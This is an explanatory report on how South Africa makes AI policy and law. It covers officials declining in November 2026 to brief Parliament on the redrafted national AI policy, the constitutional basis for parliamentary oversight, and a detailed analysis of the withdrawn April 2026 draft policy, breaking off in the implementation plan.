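# South African officials decline to brief Parliament on the AI policy redraft (November 2026)

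## How South Africa makes policy and law on AI

In November 2026 the officials rewriting South Africa's national policy on artificial intelligence told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on their work. Two outlets reported this on 24 November, in TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) and Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026). It was news partly because the committee oversees the department doing the rewriting, and its members were weighing a proposal for a dedicated AI Act at the time. The government had also published a first draft in April 2026 and withdrawn it 16 days later because it cited sources that did not exist. The new version will stay unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment, which will not happen before March 2027, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South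 Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, so a briefing was the obvious way for MPs to learn about it sooner.

### A policy and an Act

A national policy states what the government intends to do. An Act is a law that Parliament has passed and the President has signed. Until it is signed, it is a bill. People who break a law can be prosecuted, whereas a policy only sets out a ministry's goals and methods, as ETU explains in *The Policy and law making process*, a guide for the South African public.

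In ETU's example, the government decides that every child under 17 should be in school. The education department publishes a discussion paper, the Treasury replies that the state cannot afford this at once, the department decides to phase it in over five years, and Cabinet approves. The government then has a policy, but a parent who keeps a child at home breaks no law until Parliament passes an Act.

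Even if the April draft AI policy had become final, it would not by itself have required any company to change anything. Binding duties come from Acts and from the regulations that ministers make under them. Some of these already cover AI in part. For example, a firm that feeds customers' personal data into an AI system must comply with the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA), whatever the final AI policy contains.

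A policy still matters because the people who write laws tend to start from it. Policy-making "often precedes" a new law, according to People's Assembly's *How Are Laws Made?*, and policy documents often list the legal changes that a ministry will need. A bill can also start without a policy.

### From a department's draft to a law

Under section 85 of the Constitution, the President, the Deputy President and the ministers, who make up the Cabinet, develop national policy and prepare legislation. In practice, the work starts well below them, in a department.

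*Legislative processes* (2024), a set of training slides for new MPs from the Parliament of South Africa, describes the full sequence. The department develops a policy, consults on it and assesses its socio-economic impact. In the standard process, it then writes a green paper, which is a discussion document, followed by a white paper, which is a detailed statement of intent. The AI policy has gone through the same stages under other names. A "framework" in 2024 served roughly as a green paper, and a "draft policy" followed it.

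Before a draft reaches Cabinet, it goes through the clusters, which are groups of departments whose work overlaps. Directors-general, the civil servants who run the departments, meet in one set of clusters and ministers in another. Cabinet then decides whether to release the draft for public comment. Cabinet gave the AI draft this first approval in March 2026, but that did not make it official policy.

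The minister then publishes the draft in the Government Gazette, the state's official publication for notices and laws, and the public has a fixed period to comment. The planned period for the AI policy was 60 days. The department revises the text based on the comments, and Cabinet has to approve the final version.

Sources differ on the role of MPs in this process. According to Parliament of South Africa's *How a Law is Made*, parliamentary committees may propose amendments to a white paper before it returns to the ministry for a final decision. ETU says Parliament also debates and adopts the white paper, while the training slides show only Cabinet at this stage, with no committee. In all these accounts the executive makes the final decision, so MPs can question the department writing an AI policy but cannot block the policy by voting it down in committee.

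Parliament has much more power once there is a bill. If the minister decides that the policy needs a law, the department drafts a bill, assesses its impact, publishes it for comment, takes it to Cabinet and has the state law advisers certify it. The minister then introduces it in the National Assembly, the lower house. A committee of the Assembly first discusses the bill, then votes on whether it is desirable, calls for public comment, and works through the text clause by clause, with the power to amend it. The Assembly votes on the result and sends it to the National Council of Provinces, the upper house, which has 90 delegates.

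The upper house can delay but not stop an ordinary bill that does not affect the provinces, as People's Assembly explains. If it rejects a bill that does affect them, the National Assembly needs a two-thirds majority to override the rejection. The provinces share law-making power over health and schooling, so an AI Act with detailed rules for hospitals or classrooms could well be treated as a bill that affects them. The President either signs the finished bill or, if he doubts that it is constitutional, returns it to Parliament.

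Parliament says about 90% of bills begin with the executive. The rest come from individual MPs and from committees, and the committee route is directly relevant to the AI Act under discussion in November. A committee must first get the Assembly's permission by adopting a memorandum that sets out the bill's aims, its financial implications and the executive's views. It then has the bill drafted and gives the public at least three weeks to comment. According to Parliament's slides, developing such a bill in the first house takes 19 to 40 weeks on average, not counting the time the committee needs to work out the policy itself. MPs who want an AI Act therefore do not have to wait for the government's policy, but without it they would have to do much of the same thinking themselves.

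### The minister, the committee and the coalition

In this case, the department is the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT). Solly Malatsi, the minister, is its political head, and Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the director-general, runs it day to day. The National Assembly's Portfolio Committee on Communications and Digital Technologies ("the committee") oversees it. Khusela Sangoni Diko, who chairs the committee, has taken a public interest in AI. In July 2026, the Parliament of South Africa (2026) announced that she would give the keynote address at a symposium on AI governance hosted by the technology investors Prosus and Naspers.

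Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA), and Diko is an MP for a rival party, the African National Congress (ANC). The ANC's parliamentary caucus published her speech in the *SONA Debate* (2026), the annual debate on the President's State of the Nation Address.

The two parties govern together because of the election of May 2024. The ANC had held a majority in the National Assembly since the end of apartheid in 1994, but lost it in that election with about 40% of the vote. The Assembly elects the President, so the ANC needed other parties' votes to keep Cyril Ramaphosa in office. It formed what it called a government of national unity with the DA, until then the main opposition, and several smaller parties. Ramaphosa gave some ministries to these partners, including communications, which went to Malatsi.

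As a result, Malatsi, a DA minister, answers to a committee with an ANC chair. The two parties share a Cabinet, but ANC MPs have still been tough on him. After the fabricated references came to light, the ANC members who follow communications demanded that he come before the committee "at the earliest available opportunity" and identify the officials responsible. Party rivalry was obviously part of the reason, but any committee would have had grounds to demand this.

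### The policy up to early 2026

Mlindi Mashologu, a deputy director-general at the DCDT, told MPs in a briefing that work on an AI policy began in 2020 and that South Africa led the drafting of an AI blueprint for the African Union in 2021 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Timeline for SA’s national AI policy revealed*). The African Union published a continental AI strategy in July 2024 and called on its members to act. Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia moved faster than South Africa and were among the few members with national policies by the time the law firm DLA Piper wrote *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

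In August 2024 the DCDT published the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework*, which it called a first step towards the policy itself. The framework is short and general. It groups the country's situation into three forces: the push of the present (fast technical change, economic need), the pull of the future (growth, social equity, leadership in Africa) and the weight of the past (unequal access to technology, old laws, institutional inertia). It also lists "pillars" for the policy, including training, supercomputing and connectivity, AI in public administration, data protection, safety, explainable systems and reducing bias. Most pillars have an aim and a few lines of intended action, and little in them is enforceable or controversial.

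In its 2024 framework, the DCDT described the coming policy as "the foundational basis for creating AI regulations and potentially an AI Act", so the department already saw a law as a possible step after the policy. It also wrote that good policy-making relies heavily on academic research, among other sources, and that officials must evaluate this evidence critically, a standard the 2026 draft failed to meet.

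About 18 months passed between the framework and a firm timetable. Malatsi has said that nobody held the policy up on purpose and that consultation in South Africa has many layers. On 24 February 2026 the DCDT went to the committee with its plan, and on that occasion officials briefed MPs at length on a draft that Cabinet had not yet approved for release. Mashologu reported that all five government clusters had agreed the draft should go to Cabinet. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in a note on the same briefing, added that it had also cleared its impact assessment. The remaining steps were as follows:

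- early March 2026: the cluster committees
- later in March 2026: Cabinet, then publication in the Gazette
- the following 60 days: public comment
- financial year 2026/2027: revision and a final policy
- financial year 2027/2028: regulations, guidelines and strategies for particular sectors

The government's financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March. Departments plan and report by these years, which is why the deadlines for the AI policy repeatedly fall in March. A policy due "in 2026/2027" would be on time if it arrived at any point from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027.

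Some MPs thought the plan too slow and asked whether the DCDT could finish before 2027/2028. Mashologu answered that if the draft reached the Gazette in March, the final policy could be ready by the middle of the next financial year, around September 2026. Jordan-Dyani agreed that the department should look at the dates again. MPs also raised job losses, the shortage of skills, where South Africans' data would be stored, and who would regulate AI. On the last point, the DCDT said that several existing regulators, including the communications regulator ICASA, would share the work and that there would be no single AI regulator.

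In February the DCDT promised a finished policy within the 2026/2027 financial year. The draft was published in the Gazette on 10 April, slightly late, and was then withdrawn. By October the department aimed to have a new draft before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only afterwards, as van Rooyen reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). That date is still within the financial year, but the department now hopes to end the year with a draft ready for comment rather than a finished policy.

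### Timeline, August 2024 to December 2026

- August 2024: The DCDT publishes the policy framework.
- 24 February 2026: The DCDT presents its timetable to the committee.
- 25 March 2026: Cabinet approves the draft policy for public comment.
- 10 April 2026: The draft appears in the Gazette, with comments due by 10 June.
- 26 April 2026: Malatsi withdraws it over fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).
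- 26 May 2026: Malatsi and the DCDT appear before the committee; the new plan is Cabinet by November and public comment in January, according to Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026).
- 5 June 2026: The government announces Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).
- 12 June 2026: A Gazette notice makes the withdrawal formal, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).
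- 21 September 2026: Malatsi's promise of a new draft by March appears in Schutters's *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026).
- 29 October 2026: TechCentral reports a drafting deadline of 30 November and a Cabinet date of March 2027.
- 24 November 2026: News breaks that officials declined to brief the committee.
- Early December 2026: The redraft is still not public.

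## The November 2026 meeting and the claim of no mandate

The only reason the officials working on the redraft gave the committee for not briefing it was that they had no mandate. TechCentral and Whitehead reported this on the morning of Tuesday 24 November 2026. The summaries of both articles do not include the meeting's date, the officials' names, any reply from Diko or MPs of any party, or any decision. TechCentral's article appeared just after 10am, so the meeting was probably on an earlier day.

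The summaries also leave unclear what the committee had asked for. This matters because officials have much better grounds for declining to hand over an unfinished text than for declining to say when it will be finished.

"No mandate" could mean that Malatsi had not authorised these officials to speak about the redraft, in which case a short letter from him would have solved the problem. It could also mean that the DCDT believed nobody could speak about it until Cabinet had approved a text, in which case MPs would have to wait until 2027.

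The committee had good reason to want an update in November, when the redraft should have reached Cabinet under the timetable Polity reported in May.

### What the Constitution requires

Parliament's argument rests on sections 55(2) and 56 of the Constitution. Section 55(2) requires the National Assembly to create mechanisms that keep the national executive accountable to it, and to oversee how ministers and departments use their authority. In *Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker of the National Assembly* (2016), the Constitutional Court found that the Assembly had failed in this duty when it passed a resolution absolving President Jacob Zuma, whom the Public Protector had told to repay some of the public money spent on his private home at Nkandla. A missed briefing on AI is a far smaller matter, but the judgment means that MPs who let officials go unquestioned are neglecting a legal obligation.

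Section 56 allows the Assembly or any of its committees to summon any person to give evidence on oath or produce documents. They may also require any person or institution to report to them, and may compel compliance with either demand. The section has no exception for civil servants or unfinished work.

The executive relies on section 85(2)(b), which gives it the job of making national policy. The committee therefore cannot write the AI policy, insist on a clause or set the DCDT a deadline. But section 85 does not deal with what Parliament may know while the executive is making policy.

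Section 92 addresses that more directly. It makes ministers accountable to Parliament, individually and collectively, for how they use their powers, and requires them to give it "full and regular reports concerning matters under their control". A policy that the DCDT is rewriting on Malatsi's instructions is under his control, whether or not Cabinet has seen it.

Together, these sections give the claim of no mandate a narrow meaning. The committee's power to ask questions comes from the Constitution, so a minister cannot limit it by denying officials permission to speak. If the officials lacked permission, the committee had reason to turn to Malatsi, and the department as a whole still had to answer.

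### From an invitation to a summons

Committees rarely use their power to compel, and instead invite departments, which usually attend. In May, for example, the committee "invited the department to account" for the withdrawal, according to the Parliament of South Africa. An official who attends by invitation and declines to answer may annoy MPs, but commits no offence.

The position changes once a committee issues a summons, for which the Powers, Privileges and Immunities of Parliament and Provincial Legislatures Act of 2004 lays down the procedure:

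1. The committee resolves to summon a person and obtains the agreement of the Speaker, who presides over the Assembly.
2. The Secretary to Parliament, its chief administrator, issues the summons, which gives a time and place and lists any documents that the person must bring.
3. At the hearing, the committee may put the witness under oath.
4. A witness who stays away without sufficient cause, refuses the oath, does not fully answer a lawful question or fails to produce a listed document commits an offence. The maximum penalty is a fine and 12 months in prison.

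Parliament cannot impose this penalty itself. It has to refer the matter to prosecutors, who decide whether to charge the witness, and a criminal court then tries the case. This process could easily take longer than the redraft.

The Act sets heavier penalties, of up to two years in prison, for wilfully misleading a committee and for inducing someone else not to give evidence. The second offence is relevant to a claim of no mandate, because a minister who told officials to ignore a summons could be committing it. A minister may still tell officials not to volunteer anything at an ordinary briefing.

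Even under a summons, an official could argue that a question about Cabinet business was not lawful, because the offence covers only questions "lawfully put" and witnesses keep much the same legal privileges as they would have in court. No leading judgment settles how far Cabinet secrecy protects a witness before a parliamentary committee. A committee that pressed for Cabinet papers might therefore end up in litigation, but asking for a date or a budget would carry little risk of that.

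The threat of a summons is often enough to make people appear before Parliament. Markus Jooste, the former chief executive of the retailer Steinhoff, testified to MPs in September 2018 about the company's accounting scandal after Parliament summoned him. Civil servants have even more reason to appear, because they depend on Parliament for their department's budget.

A summons to a DA minister's staff would be politically awkward for the committee because it would set the ANC publicly against its coalition partner. The ANC members would also need another party's support to pass a resolution issuing the summons, since committees roughly reflect the make-up of the Assembly.

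Parliament can try easier steps first. The committee can invite Malatsi to appear in person or use section 56 to require a written report from the DCDT. Any MP can also send Malatsi a written question, which under the Assembly's rules he should answer within ten working days. None of these steps depends on whether the officials at the meeting had a mandate.

### The case for the officials

The officials' argument was good on some points. In parliamentary systems, civil servants normally speak for their minister. Under the Osmotherly Rules, the British government's guidance, officials appear before parliamentary committees on behalf of ministers and under their directions, and should not disclose the advice they have given. South Africa inherited much of its parliamentary practice from Britain, and section 92 of its Constitution also places the duty to account on ministers.

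Requiring a mandate protects MPs as well as ministers. Suppose an official had told the committee in November that the redraft would create a new AI regulator, and Malatsi had removed the clause a week later. MPs would have spent the meeting debating a proposal that no minister supported, and companies might have started preparing for it. The official would also have made a political commitment that only an elected minister should make.

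The officials probably also declined out of personal caution. Polity reported in May that the DCDT had suspended two officials over the first draft while it investigated. Anyone working on the second draft had good reason to want written permission before discussing it with MPs.

The argument from Cabinet secrecy is more complicated. Ministers have to be able to disagree in private and then defend a decision together in public. Each swears on taking office not to divulge "any secret matter entrusted to me". The Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000 (PAIA), which lets the public request official records, does not apply to the records of Cabinet and its committees. In a coalition this privacy matters more than usual, because rival parties have to settle their differences over a text before they can campaign for or against it.

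Cabinet keeps its discussions and papers private, but it regularly announces its decisions. On 5 June the Minister in the Presidency, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, told journalists that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal to allow "a rework of the AI policy" and that the new version should set national standards for the ethical use of AI, SAnews reported. Cabinet had therefore made the redraft's existence and broad purpose public.

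The redraft had also not reached Cabinet in November, and the drafters were still working towards their deadline at the end of the month. It is hard to see how a working document inside the DCDT could already be a record of Cabinet. It might become one when Malatsi submits it, but the officials could not claim that protection four months early.

They would have a stronger case under section 44 of PAIA, which allows a public body to refuse access to an official's working draft, and to advice or minutes that it prepared or obtained to help form a policy. It can also refuse if releasing a planned policy too early could reasonably be expected to make the policy fail. The redraft and its related papers fit this description almost exactly.

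PAIA governs requests from the public and does not limit what a committee may require under section 56. It is still a useful guide to what South African law treats as a fair reason for secrecy, and it gives the officials a better reason to decline than "no mandate". But section 44 lets the department choose whether to refuse or disclose.

The Constitutional Court has also held, in *President of the Republic of South Africa v M&G Media* (2011), that the state must justify a refusal to release information with evidence, not just repeat the wording of the exemption. A newspaper had asked for a report on Zimbabwe's 2002 election that two judges had written for President Thabo Mbeki, and the government refused, partly on the ground that the report had helped it form policy. The court sent the case back so that a judge could read the report in private, and the government released it in 2014. By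 that standard, simply saying that officials lack a mandate would not have been enough to refuse even a journalist's request, and a parliamentary committee has wider powers than a journalist.

### The case for the committee

MPs can do a good deal of oversight without seeing the redraft. Under the Assembly's rules, a portfolio committee may monitor and investigate a department's budget, staff, functioning and policies. Parliament's 2009 budget procedure law requires committees to assess each department every year against its plans and its spending. The AI policy was well behind the schedule the DCDT had promised for the financial year, and a committee judging the department's performance would ask why.

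The argument that only a minister answers to Parliament is weakest on spending. The Public Finance Management Act of 1999 makes the head of each department its accounting officer, who is personally responsible in law for ensuring that the department uses its funds efficiently and transparently. Jordan-Dyani holds that position in the DCDT. If MPs ask what the redraft costs, she has to account for it herself, and can hardly claim that she needs the minister's permission.

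The department's earlier conduct also counts against the refusal. At the February briefing, officials talked freely about a first draft that Cabinet had not yet approved, and nobody seems to have thought that this encroached on Cabinet's role. ITWeb reported that the meeting was meant to give MPs insight into "the crafting and implementation" of the policy. *South Africa's draft AI policy headed to cabinet* (Musgrave, 2026) names Alfred Mmoto, the deputy director-general for policy development and strategy, as one of the speakers.

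The officials could answer that in February the department had a draft that was about to go to ministers, while in November it was still writing. That is a fair reason to say less about the contents, but it does not explain why they would not report on their progress, since MPs need a progress report more when a text is late than when it is about to appear.

After withdrawing the first draft in April, Malatsi also wrote to the committee that it would be in the public interest for the department to account to Parliament and to "explain the next steps for the draft National AI Policy". ITWeb, which reported the letter, also reported that he and his officials came to the hearing in May. The same reasoning would seem to apply in November, when the department was taking those next steps.

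The committee's interest in unfinished policy was not unusual. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, featured South Africa in a webinar on how parliaments oversee AI. It described a long-standing committee that was "scrutinizing the development of a national AI policy" while learning to legislate on AI. The other example was Ireland, which has a separate parliamentary committee for AI. South Africa relies on an ordinary portfolio committee, which depends heavily on what one department is willing to tell it.

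### The text, the advice and the progress report

The strength of the officials' objection depends on what MPs wanted from them, which was probably the draft text, the advice behind it or a report on progress.

The objection to sharing the draft text is strong, at least for a meeting open to the press. The text was incomplete, Malatsi had not submitted it to Cabinet, and its contents could still change. The public would also be able to read it during the comment period. If officials refused to hand it over in November, MPs would still see it some months later.

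Section 56 does cover documents, so the committee could still try to obtain the draft. It could offer to read it in a closed meeting, which section 59 of the Constitution permits where this is reasonable and justifiable in an open and democratic society. Officials would worry about leaks, with some reason, because section 58 protects MPs from civil and criminal proceedings for what they say in the Assembly or its committees. A member who read out a clause at a later meeting would answer only to the Assembly's own rules.

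The first draft's history gives MPs an unusually good reason to ask for part of the new text early. The February briefing covered the process in detail, but fabricated references still appeared in the Gazette six weeks later. Exposing them required looking up the sources, not discussing timetables. The committee could therefore ask for the new reference list alone, or for written confirmation that a named person had checked every entry. Either would reveal very little about the government's plans, so the objection is much weaker than it is to releasing the whole draft.

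The objection has moderate force for the advice behind the draft, depending on the kind of advice. A memo in which an official warns Malatsi that a clause is unworkable deserves protection, because officials who expect their memos to reach the newspapers will write blander ones. Legal advice has its own privilege, which a summons does not remove.

It is harder to decide whether the advisory panel's recommendations should be public. According to Polity, the panel's task is to review the withdrawn draft, recommend changes or removals and replace the flawed citations. Its recommendations help to form policy, so section 44 of PAIA would allow the DCDT to withhold them from the public. But the department brought in outside experts to restore trust in the policy, and people will find it harder to trust the panel's work if they cannot see its advice. A sensible compromise would be to keep the recommendations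 private until the redraft is in the Gazette and then publish them alongside it.

The panel's membership, terms of reference, conflicts of interest and expenses are facts, not advice. ITWeb reported that MPs had already asked in May how the department chose the panel and what it would cost. Officials had no good reason to treat a follow-up question as confidential in November.

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies would have its weakest case if it refused to show a parliamentary committee the public's comments. The Gazette notice at the front of its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) warned that anyone who sent in a written submission would be consenting to its disclosure on request, unless they asked for confidentiality on one of the grounds in PAIA.

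Almost no objection remains to giving MPs a progress report, because much of what it would contain was already public. According to Schutters, Malatsi said in September that a new draft would be ready by March. In October, Whitehead cited an official as saying that the public would not see the redraft before March. Officials could have given MPs the same dates they gave the press.

A useful report would also have covered whether the drafters expected to meet their deadline at the end of November, how much the department had spent so far, and who was checking the sources this time. Officials can answer these questions without disclosing any proposal or anything a minister has said in Cabinet.

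If the officials really lacked the authority to say even this much, the duty to report fell to Malatsi under section 92. He could have met it by sending someone with permission to speak or by writing the committee a two-page letter.

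## What the withdrawn draft policy proposed

In the withdrawn 86-page draft, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies proposed seven new public bodies, stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, and programmes ranging from supercomputers to real-time translation between South Africa's 12 official languages. The department called the text "a work-in-progress" and "a point of departure" in an explanatory note at the front. It had started from the 2024 framework, drawn on 32 submissions about it, and consulted other departments through the clusters. It credited submissions from the Banking Association, Microsoft, Huawei, the power utility Eskom and a child law centre at the University of Pretoria, among others.

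The DCDT also deliberately kept much of the wording vague, using phrases such as "establish guidelines/standards", so that industry and specialists could help find the right definitions. Schutters (2026), in *Can ubuntu principles reshape South Africa's AI governance landscape?*, called this a large loophole. That seems too harsh, because a consultation draft imposes no duties that anyone could evade. But the vagueness did make it harder to comment usefully. A hospital group, for example, would have little to say about a promise to write a rule on diagnostic software until it could see the rule itself.

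A scholar writing in allAfrica's *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight* had asked Malatsi to extend the comment period, partly because the proposed institutional reforms were so significant. The minister's office replied that it could not commit to a further extension.

### Six pillars

The DCDT grouped its proposals under six pillars: skills; growth and jobs; governance; ethics and inclusion; culture and international ties; and human control of AI systems. In February, Baker McKenzie had listed five, leaving out growth and jobs.

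The draft listed dozens of "policy interventions" under its pillars, some of them specific. The state would buy AI products directly from start-ups under new legal exemptions. Multinationals would have to pay their South African AI workers equitably, and digital workers, some of whom label violent or sexual material, would get psychological care. Schools would teach AI from the earliest grades.

The purchasing exemptions partly addressed a problem that Joshua Harvey, chief executive of the start-up developer Specno, raised with Schutters a few days after publication. Harvey said that "modernisation without procurement reform is just a document", because public tenders shut out small AI firms. But the DCDT did not name the law it wanted to change, and the Treasury is responsible for procurement.

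Other interventions contradicted each other. The DCDT recommended partnerships with foreign cloud providers, but it also included "a contrary view" that relying on them endangers sensitive data, and recommended local infrastructure. A country can fund some of both, but the draft did not say how much of each.

The DCDT wanted data that is neither private nor regulated to count as a public good, which is a common argument for open data. In the next sentence, it wrote that local personal data "must be treated as a public good" too. Elsewhere it promised strict enforcement of POPIA, which is meant to stop people from treating personal data that way. The wording may have been a slip, but it was still there after the draft had gone through the clusters and Cabinet.

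In *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026), Ahmore Burger-Smidt, a director at the law firm Werksmans, found a related conflict. The DCDT endorsed data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect as little personal data as it can, but also called for a national effort to build large datasets for AI. It endorsed purpose limitation, under which data collected for one purpose should not be used for an unrelated one, although AI developers routinely reuse data. Removing names and other identifying details would ease both conflicts. The DCDT recommended this for children's data but offered no general answer.

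### Seven new bodies

The institutions drew most of the early attention. On the day of publication, TechCentral called the policy "a bureaucrat's dream". The draft gives the seven bodies these jobs:

- The National AI Commission, or National AI Office, would coordinate the policy, bring government, industry and civil society together, and track progress.
- The AI Ethics Board would "enforce ethical governance" on bias, privacy and fairness, with input from companies' own ethics boards.
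- The AI Regulatory Authority would monitor compliance, audit AI systems, issue certificates, and assess the effects of AI on human rights and gender.
- The AI Ombudsperson would let people challenge decisions that an AI system had made about them, and obtain redress.
- The AI Insurance Superfund would compensate people and organisations for harm from AI when it is hard to determine who is liable.
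- The National AI Safety Institute would work with similar institutes abroad on the science of AI safety and publish guidelines.
- The Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre would monitor public services and try to make them more efficient.

TechCentral put the number at seven, while the law firm Michalsons counted five, leaving out the Superfund and the monitoring centre.

Several law firms omitted the monitoring centre from their summaries. Its remit covers service delivery "in each sector of government and society", but the DCDT did not say what data it would collect, from whom, or on what legal authority. In another chapter, the department planned a mechanism to combine data from different sources into "a complete security and activity view". If the centre used such data, it could become a surveillance system as easily as a tool for tracking clinic queues.

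### The Superfund

The Superfund was the most original proposal and one of the least developed. The DCDT wanted to model it on the Road Accident Fund (RAF), a state fund that uses a fuel levy to compensate people injured in traffic accidents. Such a fund could help when it is hard to tell who is at fault. If a hospital's software misses a tumour, the developer, the supplier of the training data, the hospital or the doctor might be at fault, and a patient could spend years suing the wrong one.

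The RAF is an odd model for that problem. By law, a claimant must still show that a driver's negligence or other wrongful act caused the injury, and the fund then pays in the driver's place. This helps the victims of drivers who have no money or who fled the scene, but it does not help when nobody can establish fault, which is the situation the Superfund was supposed to deal with. A no-fault scheme would have been closer to what the DCDT described.

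Michalsons pointed out that the draft does not cover how the fund would raise its capital, which harms would qualify or how contributions would work, and suggested a levy on high-risk AI, compulsory contributions from firms in sensitive sectors, or money from the budget. The RAF's fuel levy is simple because nearly every driver buys fuel, but a levy on high-risk AI would first need a definition of high risk, which the DCDT had not written. The RAF has also been short of money for decades, so the comparison was unlikely to reassure the Treasury.

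Donrich Thaldar and Siddharthiya Pillay, legal scholars at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, were more positive. According to Khanyile (2026), in *Draft AI Policy*, they welcomed the fund but thought it "a blunt instrument" without an institution to run it, settle disputes by reconciliation instead of litigation, and turn the lessons into guidelines. Their reasoning is sound, because a fund can compensate a patient whose tumour the software missed, but somebody also has to make sure the error does not happen again. However, their proposal would add another institution unless the new body also took over the ombudsperson's work.

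### Legal forms and changing names

The DCDT had not decided the legal form of these bodies. It suggested that the Ethics Board could be a non-profit company, either a public entity under government influence or a more independent company with some public funding. The choice would depend on "the relationship between the Board and the DCDT". The entry for the Commission contains the same sentence, still referring to "the Board", so somebody probably copied it. The other five entries specify no legal form.

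Schutters thought this could allow political interference, although the DCDT called the Ethics Board "independent" in a later chapter. A non-profit company also cannot "enforce" anything against a bank or a software firm unless an Act gives it the power.

The draft is also inconsistent about names and roles. In the passage on how regulators would work together, it refers to an "AI Regulatory Council", presumably the AI Regulatory Authority, since the Council has the same job of monitoring compliance. It calls the monitoring centre the "central nerve-centre" in one chapter and the Commission the "nerve-centre" in another. The Authority would issue certificates, but the DCDT also wanted "an independent oversight body" to certify high-stakes systems and did not say whether it meant the Authority. A company could not have told from the draft who would inspect its products.

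### Existing regulators

Existing regulators would each oversee AI in their own field. The Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA), which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and postal services, had the most detailed new role. It would oversee AI in content recommendation, advertising and network management, and would require its licensees to assess the effects of high-risk algorithms. The Information Regulator, which enforces POPIA, would cover privacy. The Competition Commission would cover fairness in digital markets, the financial regulators would cover AI in finance, and the Human Rights Commission would cover bias and other threats to rights.

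A National AI Regulatory Forum, coordinated by the DCDT, would bring many of these bodies together. Its proposed members did not include the Human Rights Commission, the new AI Regulatory Authority, or a regulator for health or education, two sectors the DCDT had named as priorities. *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*, an opinion piece from the University of Johannesburg, criticised the omission of the higher education department from the list of bodies with defined roles.

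If a bank's AI system turned down a loan application because of where the applicant lived, the applicant could complain to the AI Ombudsperson. The Information Regulator would also have an interest, because section 71 of POPIA restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The Human Rights Commission, the Ethics Board and the AI Regulatory Authority would all have a say on bias. The financial regulators would supervise the bank, and the Superfund might pay if nobody could establish liability. The draft does not mention the National Credit Regulator, which already enforces a rejected applicant's right to be given reasons.

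The draft has no rule on whose decision would prevail. The DCDT gave itself the job of resolving disagreements between sectors, but a government department should not overrule the Information Regulator or the Human Rights Commission, whose independence the law protects.

The DCDT had promised in February that there would be no single AI regulator. The draft formally kept that promise, since the new Authority would work alongside existing regulators, but its power to audit and certify AI in any sector would make it close to a single regulator.

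Critics disagreed about whether the draft proposed too much regulation or too little. Werksmans warned of "overlap, turf disputes, and diluted accountability". Dirk Brand, a part-time lecturer at Stellenbosch University, said after the withdrawal that the DCDT could combine some of the bodies and had not examined the Information Regulator's role closely enough, according to Currency's *SA’s AI policy needs a reboot* (2026). Kaveer Beharee, founder of the firm Ubiquity AI, had the opposite concern to Schutters. He said existing regulators lack the staff and technical knowledge to enforce even POPIA, so the policy would be "a joke" without an independent, well-funded AI regulator that could prosecute.

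Both complaints stem from a shortage of skilled people. Few South Africans know how to audit a machine-learning system, and under the draft a dozen public bodies would have competed to hire them. One strong technical team shared by every regulator would probably have worked better.

### Four approaches and four levels of risk

The DCDT described four approaches to regulation and recommended combining them. An ethics-first approach would put strict safeguards in place from the start. A flexible approach would let firms test products under supervision in regulatory "sandboxes" and adjust the rules as problems appeared. An economic approach would favour uses of AI that raise productivity and create jobs. The fourth approach would follow international standards. The department acknowledged drawbacks, including that strict safeguards could slow innovation and that flexible rules could allow harm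 before anybody noticed it.

A mixture is reasonable if each sector knows which part applies to it. For example, hospitals might face strict safeguards, while a start-up that forecasts maize harvests might use a regulatory sandbox. The DCDT said that the mix should depend on each sector's needs, but left for later the decision about which parts would apply to which sectors. It also added items marked "OPTION", including principles in place of detailed rules, licences for high-risk AI, and legislation in some sectors. The law firm Webber Wentzel, in *Draft national AI policy* (2026), advised clients to expect requirements that were "similar, but not uniform" across sectors.

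The DCDT borrowed from the European Union's AI Act in deciding how strict the rules should be. That law bans a few uses, such as social scoring, imposes heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and places few or no requirements on the rest. The South African plan likewise refers to unacceptable, high, medium and low risks.

The draft gives few definitions for its risk categories. It lists credit scoring, law enforcement, healthcare and systems that control water or electricity as high-risk, but gives no test for classifying other systems and no list of unacceptable uses. Werksmans objected that this left organisations "in limbo". Leaving the details to sector regulators has some merit, because a health regulator knows more about diagnostic software than the DCDT does. Still, the department could have proposed a common test for regulators to apply.

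The draft also undercut its own risk scale in places. One passage made assessments of the effects on human rights and gender compulsory for "all AI systems", with particular emphasis on high-risk domains. Read literally, this would require an assessment even from the maker of a spam filter, although sorting systems by risk is meant to spare the makers of low-risk systems that kind of work.

The DCDT also wrote that South Africa should choose carefully which uses need oversight and should not reject every system whose workings are opaque. Schutters read this as exempting developers who claim that their systems are too advanced to explain. The draft did not go that far, because it would have required explainable systems for high-risk uses. But it did not define high risk, so a developer could argue that the requirement did not apply.

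Thaldar and Pillay thought the rules on human oversight were too strict for rural healthcare. The DCDT wanted people to be involved in critical AI decisions and to control critical systems at all times. The scholars told Khanyile that AI is meant to fill the gap in clinics with no specialist, so requiring an expert to check every result defeats the purpose. They preferred certifying systems before use. Their objection is strong, but certification cannot catch every fault that appears later with new patients or equipment. Letting a nurse override the system and refer the patient would be a sensible compromise, and the draft's wording might have allowed it.

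### The three-year plan

The DCDT planned to carry out the policy over three financial years:

- 2025/26: finish the policy, publish draft rules on unacceptable risks and start work on guidelines.
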